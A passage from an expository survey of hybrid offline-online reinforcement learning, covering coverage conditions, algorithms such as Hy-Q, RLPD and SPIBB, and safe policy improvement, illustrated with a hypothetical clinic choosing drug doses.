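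The condition on $K^{\text{on}}$ is the number of online trials needed to explore from scratch multiplied by $H\sigma$, the expected number of poorly covered decisions per episode under the best policy. With ten days and $\sigma = 0.01$, $H\sigma$ is 0.1, so the learner needs a tenth as many online trials. In the clinic, with one decision per patient and $\sigma = 0.05$, it needs a twentieth as many. The reduction shrinks quickly as episodes get longer. If the records miss one decision in ten of a ten-day treatment, $H\sigma$ is 1 and this bound does not guarantee any reduction in online trials.

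A larger example shows how the two conditions work together. It has 20 states, ten treatments, ten days and a tolerance of one point out of ten, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and $C^\star(\sigma) = 3$. Exploring from scratch takes 200,000 episodes. With records, the learner needs 20,000 online episodes and 60,000 in total, so using 40,000 old charts reduces the number of new patients needed by 180,000.

Another million charts could reduce the 20,000 online trials only by allowing a smaller $\sigma$, because $K^{\text{off}}$ doesn't appear in the condition on online episodes. If the missing combinations are only rare in the charts, a larger collection can make up for the higher ratio $C^\star(\sigma)$ that comes with a smaller $\sigma$. If the doctors never choose those combinations, $C^\star(\sigma)$ is infinite for any smaller $\sigma$, and no number of charts from the same doctors helps.

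The theorem is an upper bound, so it shows how many online trials are enough. When $\sigma$ is 0 or 1, it matches the known minimums for purely offline and purely online learning. For values between 0 and 1, the theorem alone doesn't prove that the trials are unavoidable.

The exploring policy also makes the method less attractive where trials can hurt someone. The policy is meant to fill gaps in the dataset, but the algorithm computes it without using the dataset, through a general scheme that spreads visits over everything any policy could reach. Since it also ignores rewards, it will give patients doses already known from the charts to be bad, whereas FTPedel would stop trying them. Ignoring rewards helps if people may change the reward later, because the same data can be reused.

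#### The start-up requirement

Both conditions apply only once the numbers of online and offline episodes exceed certain minimums that don't depend on $\epsilon$. One step of the proof by Li and colleagues needs a number of online episodes on the order of

$$H^{18}S^{14}A^{14}.$$

For a ten-day treatment with only two states and two doses, that is about $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ patients. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the main condition is stricter than the other only if the clinic wants a policy within about a trillionth of a point of the best one.

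The requirement is sufficient for the proof. A real learner may manage with far fewer episodes, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The result establishes how the number of online episodes needed changes with $\sigma$ when the tolerance is extremely small. It would be a mistake to use the formula to calculate how many patients a hospital must enrol.

### Giving the records to an optimistic learner

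Neither of these algorithms resembles what people run in practice. Tan and Xu therefore studied a much simpler procedure, loading the records into an optimistic learner's replay buffer. If the buffer already holds 600 records of low doses for type A, the optimistic bonus for that combination is small from the first day, so the learner tries the combinations with few records.

To analyse this, Tan and Xu split the states and actions into a covered and an uncovered part. Their bound is on regret, the total reward lost during online learning compared with acting optimally from the start. With $N_{\text{on}}$ online and $N_{\text{off}}$ recorded episodes, it has the form

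$$\sqrt{H^4\, c_{\text{off}}\, \frac{N_{\text{on}}^2}{N_{\text{off}}}} + \sqrt{H^4\, c_{\text{on}}\, N_{\text{on}}}$$

apart from a factor for the complexity of the critic. The coefficient $c_{\text{off}}$ measures how well the records represent the covered part, and $c_{\text{on}}$ how hard it is to explore the uncovered part. With plenty of records the left-hand term becomes small. In a table, $c_{\text{on}}$ grows no faster than the number of uncovered combinations, up to a logarithm, so a quarter as many gaps halves the remaining term. The split exists only in the proof, and the bound holds for the best possible one.

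In exchange for this simplicity, the algorithm needs records that represent every policy on the covered part, not just the best one, which is more than Li and colleagues require. Its bound also has extra factors of $H$, $S$ and $A$ compared with the best results for purely online learning, so it shows that records help this algorithm but not that the combination beats the best online method.

The learner behaved as intended in two simulations. The first was a forest-management problem with four states, two actions and a horizon of 20 years, in which Tan and Xu gave the learner 100 recorded episodes from a bad, a random or an optimal manager. It spent more of its online time in the uncovered part than a learner without records did when its records came from the bad or random manager, and less when they came from the optimal one. The second was a small version of Tetris with 200 recorded games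 of random play, in which the learner with records reached good coverage in fewer online games. However, Tan and Xu reduced the description of the game from 640 numbers to the 60 that best summarised the recorded play. This reduction removed many of the situations missing from the records, though Tan and Xu report similar results without it.

#### When situations share features

Tables treat each combination of state and action as unrelated to the others. Tan, Fan and Wei (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs*, studied linear problems, in which $d$ known features describe each combination, and rewards and transitions are linear in those features. One trial therefore gives information about other combinations too. A coverage gap is then a set of directions in the feature space that the records don't span, and $d_{\text{on}}$ is the number of those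 directions.

One of Tan and colleagues' two algorithms starts an optimistic learner from the records, as Tan and Xu do. When records are plentiful, it needs on the order of $d_{\text{on}}\,d\,H^3/\epsilon^2$ online episodes, compared with $d^2H^3/\epsilon^2$ for the best purely online method. With 60 features and five uncovered directions, the first bound is a twelfth of the second. The other algorithm first explores without regard to reward and then learns pessimistically, much like Li and colleagues' algorithm. Tan and colleagues add that exploring without regard to the learner's performance is untenable in cases such as a doctor treating patients.

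They were the first to show that combining recorded and online data can beat the best possible purely offline and purely online methods outside the tabular setting. But the first algorithm's guarantee holds only when the numbers of recorded and online episodes each exceed about $d^{13}H^{14}$. With $d = 60$ features and $H = 10$ days, that is about $10^{37}$ episodes of each kind.

The choice of features can also make a gap appear closed. Suppose the clinic describes each case by the patient's type and the dose, and assumes that the two effects add up. The log has type A patients on low and high doses, and type B patients on the low dose only. Under this assumption, the clinic can predict the result of the high dose for type B by adding the difference between the doses for type A to the low-dose result for type B. The log then covers every feature direction, so the theory calls for no exploration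 of the high dose. But if weak kidneys make the high dose dangerous for type B patients, the effects don't add up and the prediction is wrong. The clinic can add a feature for the combination of type B and high dose, but the log has no data on that combination, so the gap returns. Theorems about linear problems assume that the features are correct, so they don't account for this error.

### Why the negative and positive results agree

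Xie and colleagues proved that mixing offline data with online trials doesn't help, whereas later articles, which counted different quantities and covered a different set of problems, proved that it does.

In the three-state example, the saving depends on whether the recorded trials are counted. To settle the state with the similar actions, the records must contain on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ trials, or 10,000 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. If those trials count the same as new ones, as they do for Xie and colleagues, the mixture needs 10,000 plus 1,600 episodes, which is no fewer than online learning needs. The mixture saves episodes only when the records were already collected for another purpose. A hospital with old charts is therefore right to leave the recorded trials out of the count, but one that is about to run a new study, and can choose how many patients the doctor treats, should include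 them.

Li and colleagues do count the records in their condition on the total. Their gain comes from structure in the problem that, as they point out, the worst case lacks. In the hardest cases of Xie and colleagues, the doctor picks evenly among $K$ doses everywhere, so every combination the best policy uses has about the same coverage. Setting aside the worst-covered 1 per cent leaves 99 per cent that are no better, and $C^\star(\sigma)$ stays near $K$. The exception in the 2021 article, with its well-covered early days, has the kind of structure that Li and colleagues exploit.

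Two bounds from 2025 support this reading. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* considers problems with a single decision per episode, where it is known in advance how well the offline records carry over to the policy being sought. In the worst case, combining those records with online trials is again no better than using only the better of the two sources.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, seem to contradict this. They add the records to an online algorithm and obtain an error on the order of

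$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C + N_1}}$$

with $N_0$ recorded and $N_1$ online episodes, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. $C$ is their own version of concentrability, which compares the uncertainty about the best policy's value with the uncertainty about the old policy's value. One recorded episode is then worth $1/C$ of an online one. With $C = 4$, a thousand charts replace 250 new patients.

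Huang and colleagues correctly present this as an improvement on both pure approaches. By this formula, a mixture is equivalent to at most twice as many episodes as the better source alone, because a sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one. Theorists who ignore constant factors count that as no gain, but in practice halving the number of patients in a trial would matter a great deal.

The formula also gives the right answer for a true gap. If the doctors never give type B the high dose, more charts reduce the uncertainty about the doctors' policy but not about the high dose. $C$ then grows in proportion to $N_0$, so $N_0/C$ stops rising. Large savings therefore depend on uneven coverage, where the records are enough to determine most of the decisions and only a small, separate part remains uncertain.

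### When only the critic survives

All these learners keep the records, or at least know how often each combination appears in them. In much offline-to-online fine-tuning, the learner keeps only a pretrained critic. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, asked how many online episodes such a critic saves.

In the worst case, starting from a critic saves no online episodes, even if the critic is nearly right everywhere. One construction pairs a family of linear problems with a single critic whose estimates are within $\zeta H$ of the true optimal values for every state, action and problem in the family. Every learner that starts from this critic still needs on the order of $H^3d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes to bring its average loss down to $\epsilon$, as many as a learner that starts without a critic.

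A "nearly right" critic can still have errors much larger than the accuracy the learner needs. For a ten-day treatment and $\zeta = 0.05$, the critic may be off by half a point out of ten. The theorem applies only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than a fixed fraction of that error. A clinic that wants to be within 0.01 points of the best policy gets little help from estimates that can be wrong by 0.5, since the best dose may be better than the second-best by less than the error. The theorem doesn't rule out a critic that quickly brings the learner to within half a point, which would be enough for many purposes.

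Li and Zhang also describe a condition under which the critic again reduces the number of online trials needed. Its estimate for each state and action must be either exactly right or off by at least a fixed amount $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of Wagenmaker and Pacchiano). Their algorithm can then identify where to use the critic's estimate and where to replace it with an optimistic one. They motivate the condition with maze tasks, in which a critic may be accurate for starting points covered by the data and far off for others. But a critic trained on a finite number of noisy records will rarely be exactly right anywhere, so the condition is better read as an idealisation.

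A critic gives one number for each action and doesn't show how many patients that number is based on. Its estimate of 0.5 for the high dose looks the same whether it comes from 400 cases or from extrapolation. A hospital that has to delete its charts for privacy reasons could still keep a table of how often it gave each dose to each type of patient, and a learner could use that table to see which of the critic's estimates are supported by data.

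## Three goals that need different amounts of exploration

The estimate of 25 high doses for type B patients assumed that the clinic wanted to know that its policy was within 0.01 points of the best one. A clinic that only wants to have a good policy may need no high doses, because the low dose may already be best for type B. If a clinic instead wants its patients to lose as little as possible while it learns, the right number of high doses depends on how many more type B patients it will see. Testing the high dose 25 times makes little sense if the clinic will see only 30 more, but may well be worthwhile if it will see 10,000.

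### Having a good policy and knowing that it is good

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano call learning *verifiable* if the learner, when it stops, can guarantee at a stated confidence that its policy is near-optimal. In unverifiable learning, the policy may be just as good, but the learner can't guarantee it. In the extreme case where all doses work about equally well, every policy is near-optimal before anyone collects any data, but showing this requires trials of every dose.

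Their main example has $A$ options, and the records cover only the best one. It earns 1 point on average over a large number of trials. Each of the others would earn $1-3\epsilon$, but nobody has tried them. A pessimistic learner gives the untried options the lowest possible estimates and returns the recorded option, which is the right choice and costs no new trials. It would have returned the same option if one of the others had been better, because the records would have looked the same. To rule that out, a learner needs on the order of

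$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

trials of every other option, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error.

With ten options and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, that is about 1,200 trials for each of nine options, or 10,800 in total. This count leaves out constants. The expression in the proof, $\log(1/2.4\delta)/9\epsilon^2$, includes them and gives about 94 trials per option, or 850 in total. Every trial goes to an option that earns 0.15 points less than the recorded one, so even on the smaller count, the learner gives up almost 130 points to confirm a choice it could have made at the start.

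The example assumes that an untried option could score more than 1. If scores have a known maximum, the records may be enough. Suppose the 50 type B patients in the clinic's log averaged 0.98 on the low dose, on a scale that ends at 1. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the true average is above 0.8, so no other dose can be more than 0.2 points better. The clinic's tolerance of 0.01 per patient allows a difference of up to 0.2 for type B, so the clinic has its guarantee for type B without giving anyone the high dose.

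In general, records that support a guarantee by themselves have to cover more than the best policy. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that it is enough for them to cover every policy, with less coverage for worse ones. A policy that falls 0.5 points short of the best needs about a hundredth of the data required for one that falls 0.05 short. (Their theorem also asks for a minimum of data in every direction of the feature space, which they think is an artefact of the proof.)

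Outside advice doesn't greatly reduce the number of online trials needed for the guarantee. If a consultant hands the clinic a finished policy, checking that it is near-optimal takes about as many trials as finding such a policy. Checking is much faster only when the policy is poor. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, the main part of the trial count falls by a factor of about 36 if the policy is 0.3 points short of optimal.

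Wagenmaker and Pacchiano observe that much of the recent theory of offline learning is unverifiable, though authors rarely mention it. The bound by Li and colleagues has the same limitation. It depends on $\sigma$, the share of the best policy's decisions that the records miss, and a clinic that doesn't know $\sigma$ can't tell whether it has run enough trials, whereas FTPedel provides a guarantee when it stops.

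### Losing little while learning

Regret depends on what the learner tries along the way as well as on the policy it ends up with. Huang and colleagues, whose formula for the final error was $1/\sqrt{N_0/C + N_1}$, derived a similar one for regret. Without constants and logarithms, it is

$$ \text{regret} \approx \frac{N_1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_{\text{bad}} + N_1}}$$

with $N_0$ recorded and $N_1$ online episodes. In the error formula, $C$ describes how poorly the records cover the best policy. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest value of the same coefficient among all policies that are clearly worse than the best. For regret, too, they prove a lower bound of the same form.

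A simple example has ten options, one decision per episode, 30,000 recorded trials and 1,000 new ones. Here, the coefficient for an option is one divided by its share of the recorded trials.

| Records | Final error | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 32 |
| 30,000 trials of the best option | 0.006 | 32 |
| 3,000 trials of each option | 0.016 | 16 |

Records of the best option alone cut the final error to less than a fifth but don't reduce regret. Spreading the same number of trials over all ten options halves regret, but the final error is almost three times as large as with the best option alone.

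The difference arises because the algorithm acts optimistically in every online episode and switches to pessimism only to choose the policy it returns. However much it knows about the recorded option, it still has to try each of the other nine. In a simulation with five states, ten actions and three steps per episode, Huang and colleagues found that records from an optimal policy even led to slightly more regret than no records, because the learner turned to actions that were rare in the records, and these were the bad ones.

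A learner that copied the optimal policy's records would have no regret. Huang and colleagues reject copying because the learner doesn't know that the records come from an optimal policy. If an untried option were 0.15 points better than the recorded one, copying would lose 150 points over 1,000 episodes and keep losing at the same rate.

The regret formula can understate the value of the records. If they cover the best option and eight of the nine inferior ones, $C_{\text{bad}}$ is still infinite because of the ninth, so the formula shows no benefit even though a learner would have only one option left to investigate.

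### The value of recorded mistakes

An optimistic learner doesn't have to repeat bad decisions that are already in its data. In the clinic, 25 old charts of type B patients who did badly on the high dose could spare about 25 new patients the same experience. Charts from doctors who always chose correctly can't do this, so they are the worst data for a learner that explores, although they are the best for one that copies or stays close to the data.

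If, before training, a hospital deletes the charts of patients who received the wrong dose so that the program learns only from good practice, it also deletes the evidence that would keep an optimistic learner away from that dose. Incident reports can't fully replace those charts, because they usually leave out patients who received the same dose and came to no harm, and estimating the risk requires both kinds of cases.

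Huang and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants low regret should collect offline data with a variety of sub-optimal policies. This is good advice for a simulator or for choosing among existing archives. On a hospital ward, deliberately collecting records of bad doses would harm the same number of patients, only earlier, before anyone starts counting regret. Offline data reduces the total harm only when the mistakes have already happened, for example at another hospital or under an older treatment standard.

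### Improving on the current policy without new trials

The cost of verification might seem to imply that a hospital can't responsibly adopt a learned policy until it has tested every alternative. That would follow if the hospital needed to know that the new policy was nearly the best possible. Often it needs to know only that the new policy is no worse than what its doctors do now. Researchers call this problem *safe policy improvement*, and they state the guarantee as

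$$\Pr\left(V^{\text{new}} \ge V^{\text{old}} - \zeta\right) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $V$ is the value of a policy and $\zeta$ a tolerated loss.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts from a result that covers both kinds of guarantee. If every combination of state and action appears in the records at least $N_\wedge$ times, the policy that looks best in the records is within $\zeta$ of the best possible one, and therefore at most $\zeta$ worse than the old policy. Real records almost never meet this condition. The paper's algorithm, SPIBB, therefore keeps the old policy's probability for any action recorded fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in a given state. It gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action that looks best.

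The clinic's log records 600 low, 300 medium and 50 high doses for type A patients. With a threshold of 100, the algorithm can compare low with medium for these patients but must leave the high dose at its old share of about 5 per cent. Type B patients received each dose fewer than 100 times, so they continue to get the low dose.

Suppose type A patients averaged 0.85 on the medium dose and 0.70 on the low one. Using the intervals from the first section, with $\delta$ at 0.05, the true average is at least 0.77 for medium and at most 0.76 for low. Without any new trials, the clinic can therefore be 95 per cent confident that moving type A patients from low to medium helps them, and its best estimate of the gain is 0.09 points averaged over all patients. It still doesn't know whether the high dose would be better for type B patients, but this doesn't affect the guarantee because their dose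 stays the same.

The copying can look excessive, because SPIBB still gives the high dose to one in twenty type A patients even if it also did badly in the 50 who received it. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can reduce the share of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. The variant has no proven guarantee, but it was even safer than the original in their experiments.

The hospital doesn't have to know its doctors' exact prescribing rule. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that a version of the guarantee still holds when the algorithm estimates the old policy from the same records, as it usually must when people made the decisions.

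### Where the improvement guarantee fails

For problems with many steps, the proofs require far more data than anyone has. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) considered a problem with 100 states and four actions, where no policy can have a return above 1. To ensure with 90 per cent confidence that the loss is at most 0.1, the original SPIBB bound requires about 100 million records of each state-action pair. Their improved bounds still require more than 10 million.

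In practice, people set the threshold by hand. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used thresholds of three and seven. Putting seven into one of the improved formulas for the 100-state problem gives a tolerated loss of about 170 points on that same scale, before subtracting the estimated gain, which makes the guarantee meaningless. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. They also showed that Soft-SPIBB, a popular relaxation of the method, was not provably safe, although its inventors had believed it was, and they corrected the flaw.

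The method is better supported than its guarantee. Wienhöft and colleagues repeated their experiments 1,000 times at each dataset size on three small benchmarks. Learning without the fallback to the old policy was unreliable on all three, and at several dataset sizes its worst runs performed well below the old policy. This is good evidence for copying the old policy where data are scarce, though a hospital couldn't cite it as proof about its own patients.

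Knowledge about the problem can reduce the data requirement. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool records from different situations known to share the same probabilities, such as the failure of one component in several configurations of a robot. Combined with methods for ruling out actions that can't be optimal, this cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude in their tests. But if the shared probabilities are assumed wrongly, pooling can hide gaps in the data, as badly chosen features can.

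"Safe" here refers to average reward compared with the old policy, not to freedom from harm. Galesloot and colleagues point out that the approach assumes the old policy is safe and sets no limit on how often the new one reaches a dangerous state. They add a *shield*, a filter that removes actions whose risk might exceed a set limit. Given a list of unsafe states and possible transitions, the shield computes the worst risk consistent with the records. In a small Pacman maze, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average run without a shield.

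The clinic's 50 type B patients, none of whom bled on the low dose, are too few for a shield to certify that dose. With the interval that Galesloot and colleagues use, at 90 per cent confidence for the whole model, the risk could still be as high as 23 per cent, above the 20 per cent limit they set in three of their four benchmarks. (They chose the interval for its simplicity, and tighter ones exist.) The shield would then fall back on the low dose, because it is closest to the limit, but without a guarantee.

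An average can also improve while one group of patients suffers. Suppose again that the clinic's log leaves out kidney function and so merges the two types. The doctors' policy, as estimated from this log, gives 30 per cent of all patients the medium dose, although no type B patient ever received it. SPIBB would then move nearly everyone to medium. If that leaves each type B patient half a point worse off, the average still rises by about 0.065 points, because type A patients gain more in total. The guarantee of doing no worse than the doctors still holds, even though the patients they were protecting are worse off. Copying the old policy protects these patients only if the records contain the information the doctors acted on.

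Most of these guarantees concern offline learning with a small table of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks that learn online. Its algorithm keeps each update close to the current policy, and it matched or exceeded strong existing methods on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

A hospital could also repeat the offline procedure, using each new policy to collect the records for training the next. SPIBB keeps the doctors' occasional high doses for type A, so records of them accumulate and their number will eventually pass the threshold. The doctors never gave high doses for type B, so SPIBB has none to copy, and the hospital will not collect any records of them however many rounds it runs.

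## Learning from old and new data together

A hospital that lets its program keep learning can train it on both old charts and new patients. The simplest methods of this kind give the program no bonus or penalty for trying unfamiliar doses. They rely on the charts to show where good treatment leads and on new results to correct mistakes.

### Hy-Q

Hy-Q, the simple hybrid learner from Song and colleagues, follows the *greedy* policy, which always gives the dose its critic currently rates highest. The critic at first rates every dose at zero, and after each round Hy-Q refits it on old and new steps together. Each refit works backwards from day ten, where it fits the critic to the rewards alone. For day nine, it uses the Q-learning target with the new estimates for day ten, and so on back to day one. The *Bellman error* is the gap between the critic's estimate for a step and the average target.

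To see why this can work without deliberate exploration, suppose the charts cover some good policy. The current policy's shortfall has two parts:

$$V^{\text{good}} - V^{\text{now}} = (V^{\text{good}} - \hat V) + (\hat V - V^{\text{now}}),$$

where $\hat V$ is the total reward the critic predicts for the current policy. The first part can be large only if the critic makes errors on steps that the good policy takes. The charts contain those steps, and every refit includes them, so these errors stay small. The second part can be large only if the critic is wrong about steps the program itself takes. In that case, the next patients' results will differ from its predictions, and the refit will correct it. So either the predictions hold, and the program does about as well as the good policy, or it learns something new.

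This helps only if the critic eventually stops making new errors. Song and colleagues therefore assume a bounded *bilinear rank*, $d$. Roughly, the critic can be wrong in only $d$ independent ways across all the situations that policies can reach, so correcting it in one situation also corrects it in many others. When the critic is a table, $d$ is at most the number of state-action combinations, which is six in the clinic. They also assume that the critic can represent the exact target of every refit.

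Under these assumptions, Hy-Q comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after a total number of samples, old and new, on the order of

$$\frac{C^2\, V_{\max}^2\, H^3\, d\, \log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible total reward, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of critics the program can choose from. The coefficient $C$ compares the critic's average error in the situations the best policy reaches with its typical error in the records. If $C$ doubles, the program needs four times as many samples.

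#### When coverage is poor

If the high dose is best for type B patients and the critic is a table, $C$ is infinite, like $C^\star$. Hy-Q can still match the best policy that the log covers, but a pessimistic learner could get close to that policy without any new trials.

Whether Hy-Q ever gives the high dose to a type B patient depends on how its critic fills in the missing value. If the critic is a table that leaves the value at zero, Hy-Q never tries the dose. A neural network that extrapolates from type A patients may rate the dose highly, which would lead Hy-Q to try it. Neither outcome depends on how useful or dangerous the trial would be. The records can therefore replace deliberate exploration only where they already contain what exploration would have found. Tan and Xu's optimistic learner deliberately tries the missing dose, whereas Hy-Q does so only if its critic happens to overrate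 that dose.

New trials can help even when the records cover the best policy. In an example that Song and colleagues take from earlier work, the first action leads either to state B, where every action earns a point, or to state C, where only one of two actions does. The records cover B but not C. The critic assigns a point to one action in C, though possibly the wrong one, so it rates both states equally. An offline learner may therefore choose C and then pick the wrong action there. A learner that can run new trials would discover the mistake on its first visit to C.

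None of this contradicts the finding by Xie and colleagues that mixing offline and online data saves no episodes in the worst case. Song and colleagues mainly claim a gain in computation. Working out a correct optimistic bonus or pessimistic penalty can be intractable with complicated critics, while Hy-Q needs only ordinary regression.

#### Two games that defeat random play

Song and colleagues first tested Hy-Q on a simulated combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions at each. One wrong action rules out the full reward, so random play succeeds about once in $10^{100}$ attempts. In the harder of their two datasets, the states came from the optimal policy but the actions were random, so copying the recorded actions failed. A standard pessimistic method also failed. Hy-Q solved the lock with 500,000 recorded steps and at most 25 million new ones, a fifth to a tenth of what the best purely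 online method needed.

The other test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must make long sequences of moves before scoring. Song and colleagues trained an expert that scored about 6,400 points and used its play to build three datasets. The easy dataset was all expert play, the medium was 20 per cent random play, and the hard was half random. Hy-Q received 100,000 recorded steps, and the purely offline methods received a million.

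The pessimistic offline method failed on all three datasets. Copying did reasonably well on the first two and failed on the third, as did an older hybrid method designed for expert demonstrations. Hy-Q learned well from all three, and needed less than a tenth as many online steps as Random Network Distillation, an online method that rewards the player for reaching unfamiliar screens.

However, Song and colleagues had trained their expert with Random Network Distillation, an exploration method, and the comparison doesn't count that exploration. It therefore shows how much a second learner saves once a first one has explored, which is the situation of a hospital with good charts.

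### Other offline algorithms

Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked which other offline algorithms can learn in this way. Their procedure, H2O, gives an offline algorithm equal amounts of old and new data, runs the resulting policy for one episode, adds the outcome and repeats. After $T$ rounds it returns one of the $T$ policies at random. For the algorithms they study, the average shortfall is at most on the order of

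$$H\sqrt{\frac{(C^\star + C_{\text{cov}})\,ab}{T}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the offline algorithm. $C_{\text{cov}}$, or *coverability*, describes how well the best conceivable dataset would cover every policy. For the clinic it is 3, the value for a log of random doses. If the low dose is best for type B, the sum in the formula is about 6.2. If the high dose is best, H2O has the same limitation as Hy-Q.

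The theorem applies only to offline algorithms whose error depends in a particular way on how well the data cover two policies, the best one and the one the algorithm returns. Amortila and colleagues prove that three types of algorithm meet this condition, including the refitting step in Hy-Q. The work is purely theoretical, and its guarantee is an average over all rounds, including the early ones when the policies may be poor.

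The benefit of adding an offline algorithm varies widely between tasks. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) ran offline algorithms on the data that online learners had collected themselves. They scaled scores so that 100 is what an ordinary online learner reaches after 1.5 million steps. After about a million steps, adding an offline algorithm raised the score from 114 to 407 on one simulated kitchen task, but only from 108 to 128 on a pen-turning task.

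### RLPD

Hy-Q's theory assumes a well-behaved critic, which a neural network often isn't. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, looked for the fewest changes that would let a standard online algorithm use old data reliably. Their method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), starts online training with a random policy and an untrained critic. It makes three changes to the standard algorithm.

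The first is to draw half of each training batch from the old data and half from the new. Suppose a hospital has a million recorded steps and 10,000 new ones. If it pools them, only about one step in a hundred in a typical batch is new, so the new results have little effect on what the program learns. If it has only a few dozen recorded steps, the new data soon far outnumber them. When Ball and colleagues pooled the data, large amounts of mediocre old data helped the learner at first but later limited its improvement. With a handful of expert demonstrations, pooling made learning slower on one task and less stable on another.

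The second change is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a fixed length. Without it, a critic can give an untried action an enormous value, use that value as a target for other steps, and push its estimates up without limit. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the rescaled signal and $w$ the weights of the final layer, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|,$$

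where relu sets negative numbers to zero. The bound also holds for actions absent from the data, so their values are unlikely to rise far above those the critic has learned from real results. Ball and colleagues tested this on three simulated robot-hand tasks, giving the learner only the 22 expert demonstrations out of 500 recorded attempts. With layer normalisation, RLPD beat earlier methods that had all the data. Without it, RLPD made no progress on any of the three tasks.

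The third change is to use ten critics instead of the usual two. RLPD updates its networks many times for each new step, to get as much as possible out of the data, and a single critic updated this often tends to overfit. Ten critics generally worked better than two other common remedies for overfitting. With only two critics, performance fell on tasks that use camera images as input.

RLPD uses layer normalisation to limit how badly the critic can overrate an untried action, but it is not pessimistic, so the critic can still rate that action above a familiar one. Ball and colleagues wanted this so that the learner would remain free to explore. They found that a common cautious rule, taking the lower of two critics' estimates, hurt performance on a large maze and on a simulated humanoid. In a hospital, stable training therefore doesn't prevent the program from giving type B patients the high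 dose.

RLPD also has the problem of starting from a random policy. Ball and colleagues report that it needs on the order of 10,000 online steps to reach the level at which pretrained methods begin. A simulated robot can take that many steps quickly, but on a ward they would mean thousands of doses chosen by a program worse than one trained on the charts beforehand.

In 2023, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results on 21 simulated tasks, improving on them by up to 2.5 times, and was the first method to solve all six mazes in a widely used benchmark. Later methods have overtaken it on many of these tasks, and it now often serves as a baseline or a component.

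### How much of each batch should be old

Ball and colleagues found that RLPD was not very sensitive to the proportion of old data, and recommended half as the best compromise. The proportion had larger effects in newer comparisons with other algorithms. In *ROAD*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained agents on 24 simulated tasks, then continued training them online with different fixed shares of old data. They scored the agents on a scale where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

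| Share of old data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54.1 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 72.0 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Each of the six fixed shares of old data was best on at least one task, and 10 per cent was best on eight. On the three kitchen tasks, agents without old data scored 10 or less, while those with a 10 per cent share scored between 38 and 52. On one maze, the score fell from 70 to 8 when the share rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each setting had only four runs.

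The adaptive method chooses among five shares as training proceeds. It favours shares that make the critic rate the current policy above the recorded actions in old states, as long as the critic doesn't do the same in new states, where high ratings are more likely to be errors. It also outperforms picking the best fixed share for each task in hindsight, which would average 66.4. The score it uses to choose shares depends on the critic's accuracy on the old data, and Yang and colleagues warn that this score may become unreliable when the records are sparse or narrow.

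Old data from a bad policy slow learning down. Song, Lee and Park (2025), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, weighted each recorded episode by how likely the current policy would be to take the same actions. With data from random behaviour on simulated walking robots, this raised the average score to 32.0, from 22.6 with batches split evenly between old and new data. With data from better policies, the gain was much smaller, from 97.7 to 100.3. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* also reports that the critic fits the new data less closely when it has to fit the old data too.

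Discarding low-scoring episodes helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Song, Lee and Park also tried keeping only the 50,000 steps from the highest-scoring recorded episodes. Compared with half-and-half batches, this raised the average score from 75.1 to 80.7 on walking tasks with mixed-quality data but lowered it from 84.8 to 75.6 in the mazes. In a maze, an episode that never reaches the goal may still contain the only record of a useful corridor. Weighting by similarity carries its own risk where mistakes are dangerous, because once the policy avoids a harmful action, the records of that action count for less in training.

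### When the environment has changed

The guarantees for Hy-Q and H2O assume that the old and new data come from the same environment. If the environments differ, the sampling rule affects how long the resulting error lasts.

Suppose again that the manufacturer doubles the strength of the tablets. For type A patients, the low dose now earns 0.85 points on average, as the medium dose used to, and the medium dose earns 0.50. The charts still show 0.70 for low and 0.85 for medium. A program that pools the old and new cases and gives the dose with the highest average will prescribe medium to about 225 type A patients before its estimate for medium drops below 0.70. It then switches to the low dose and stays there.

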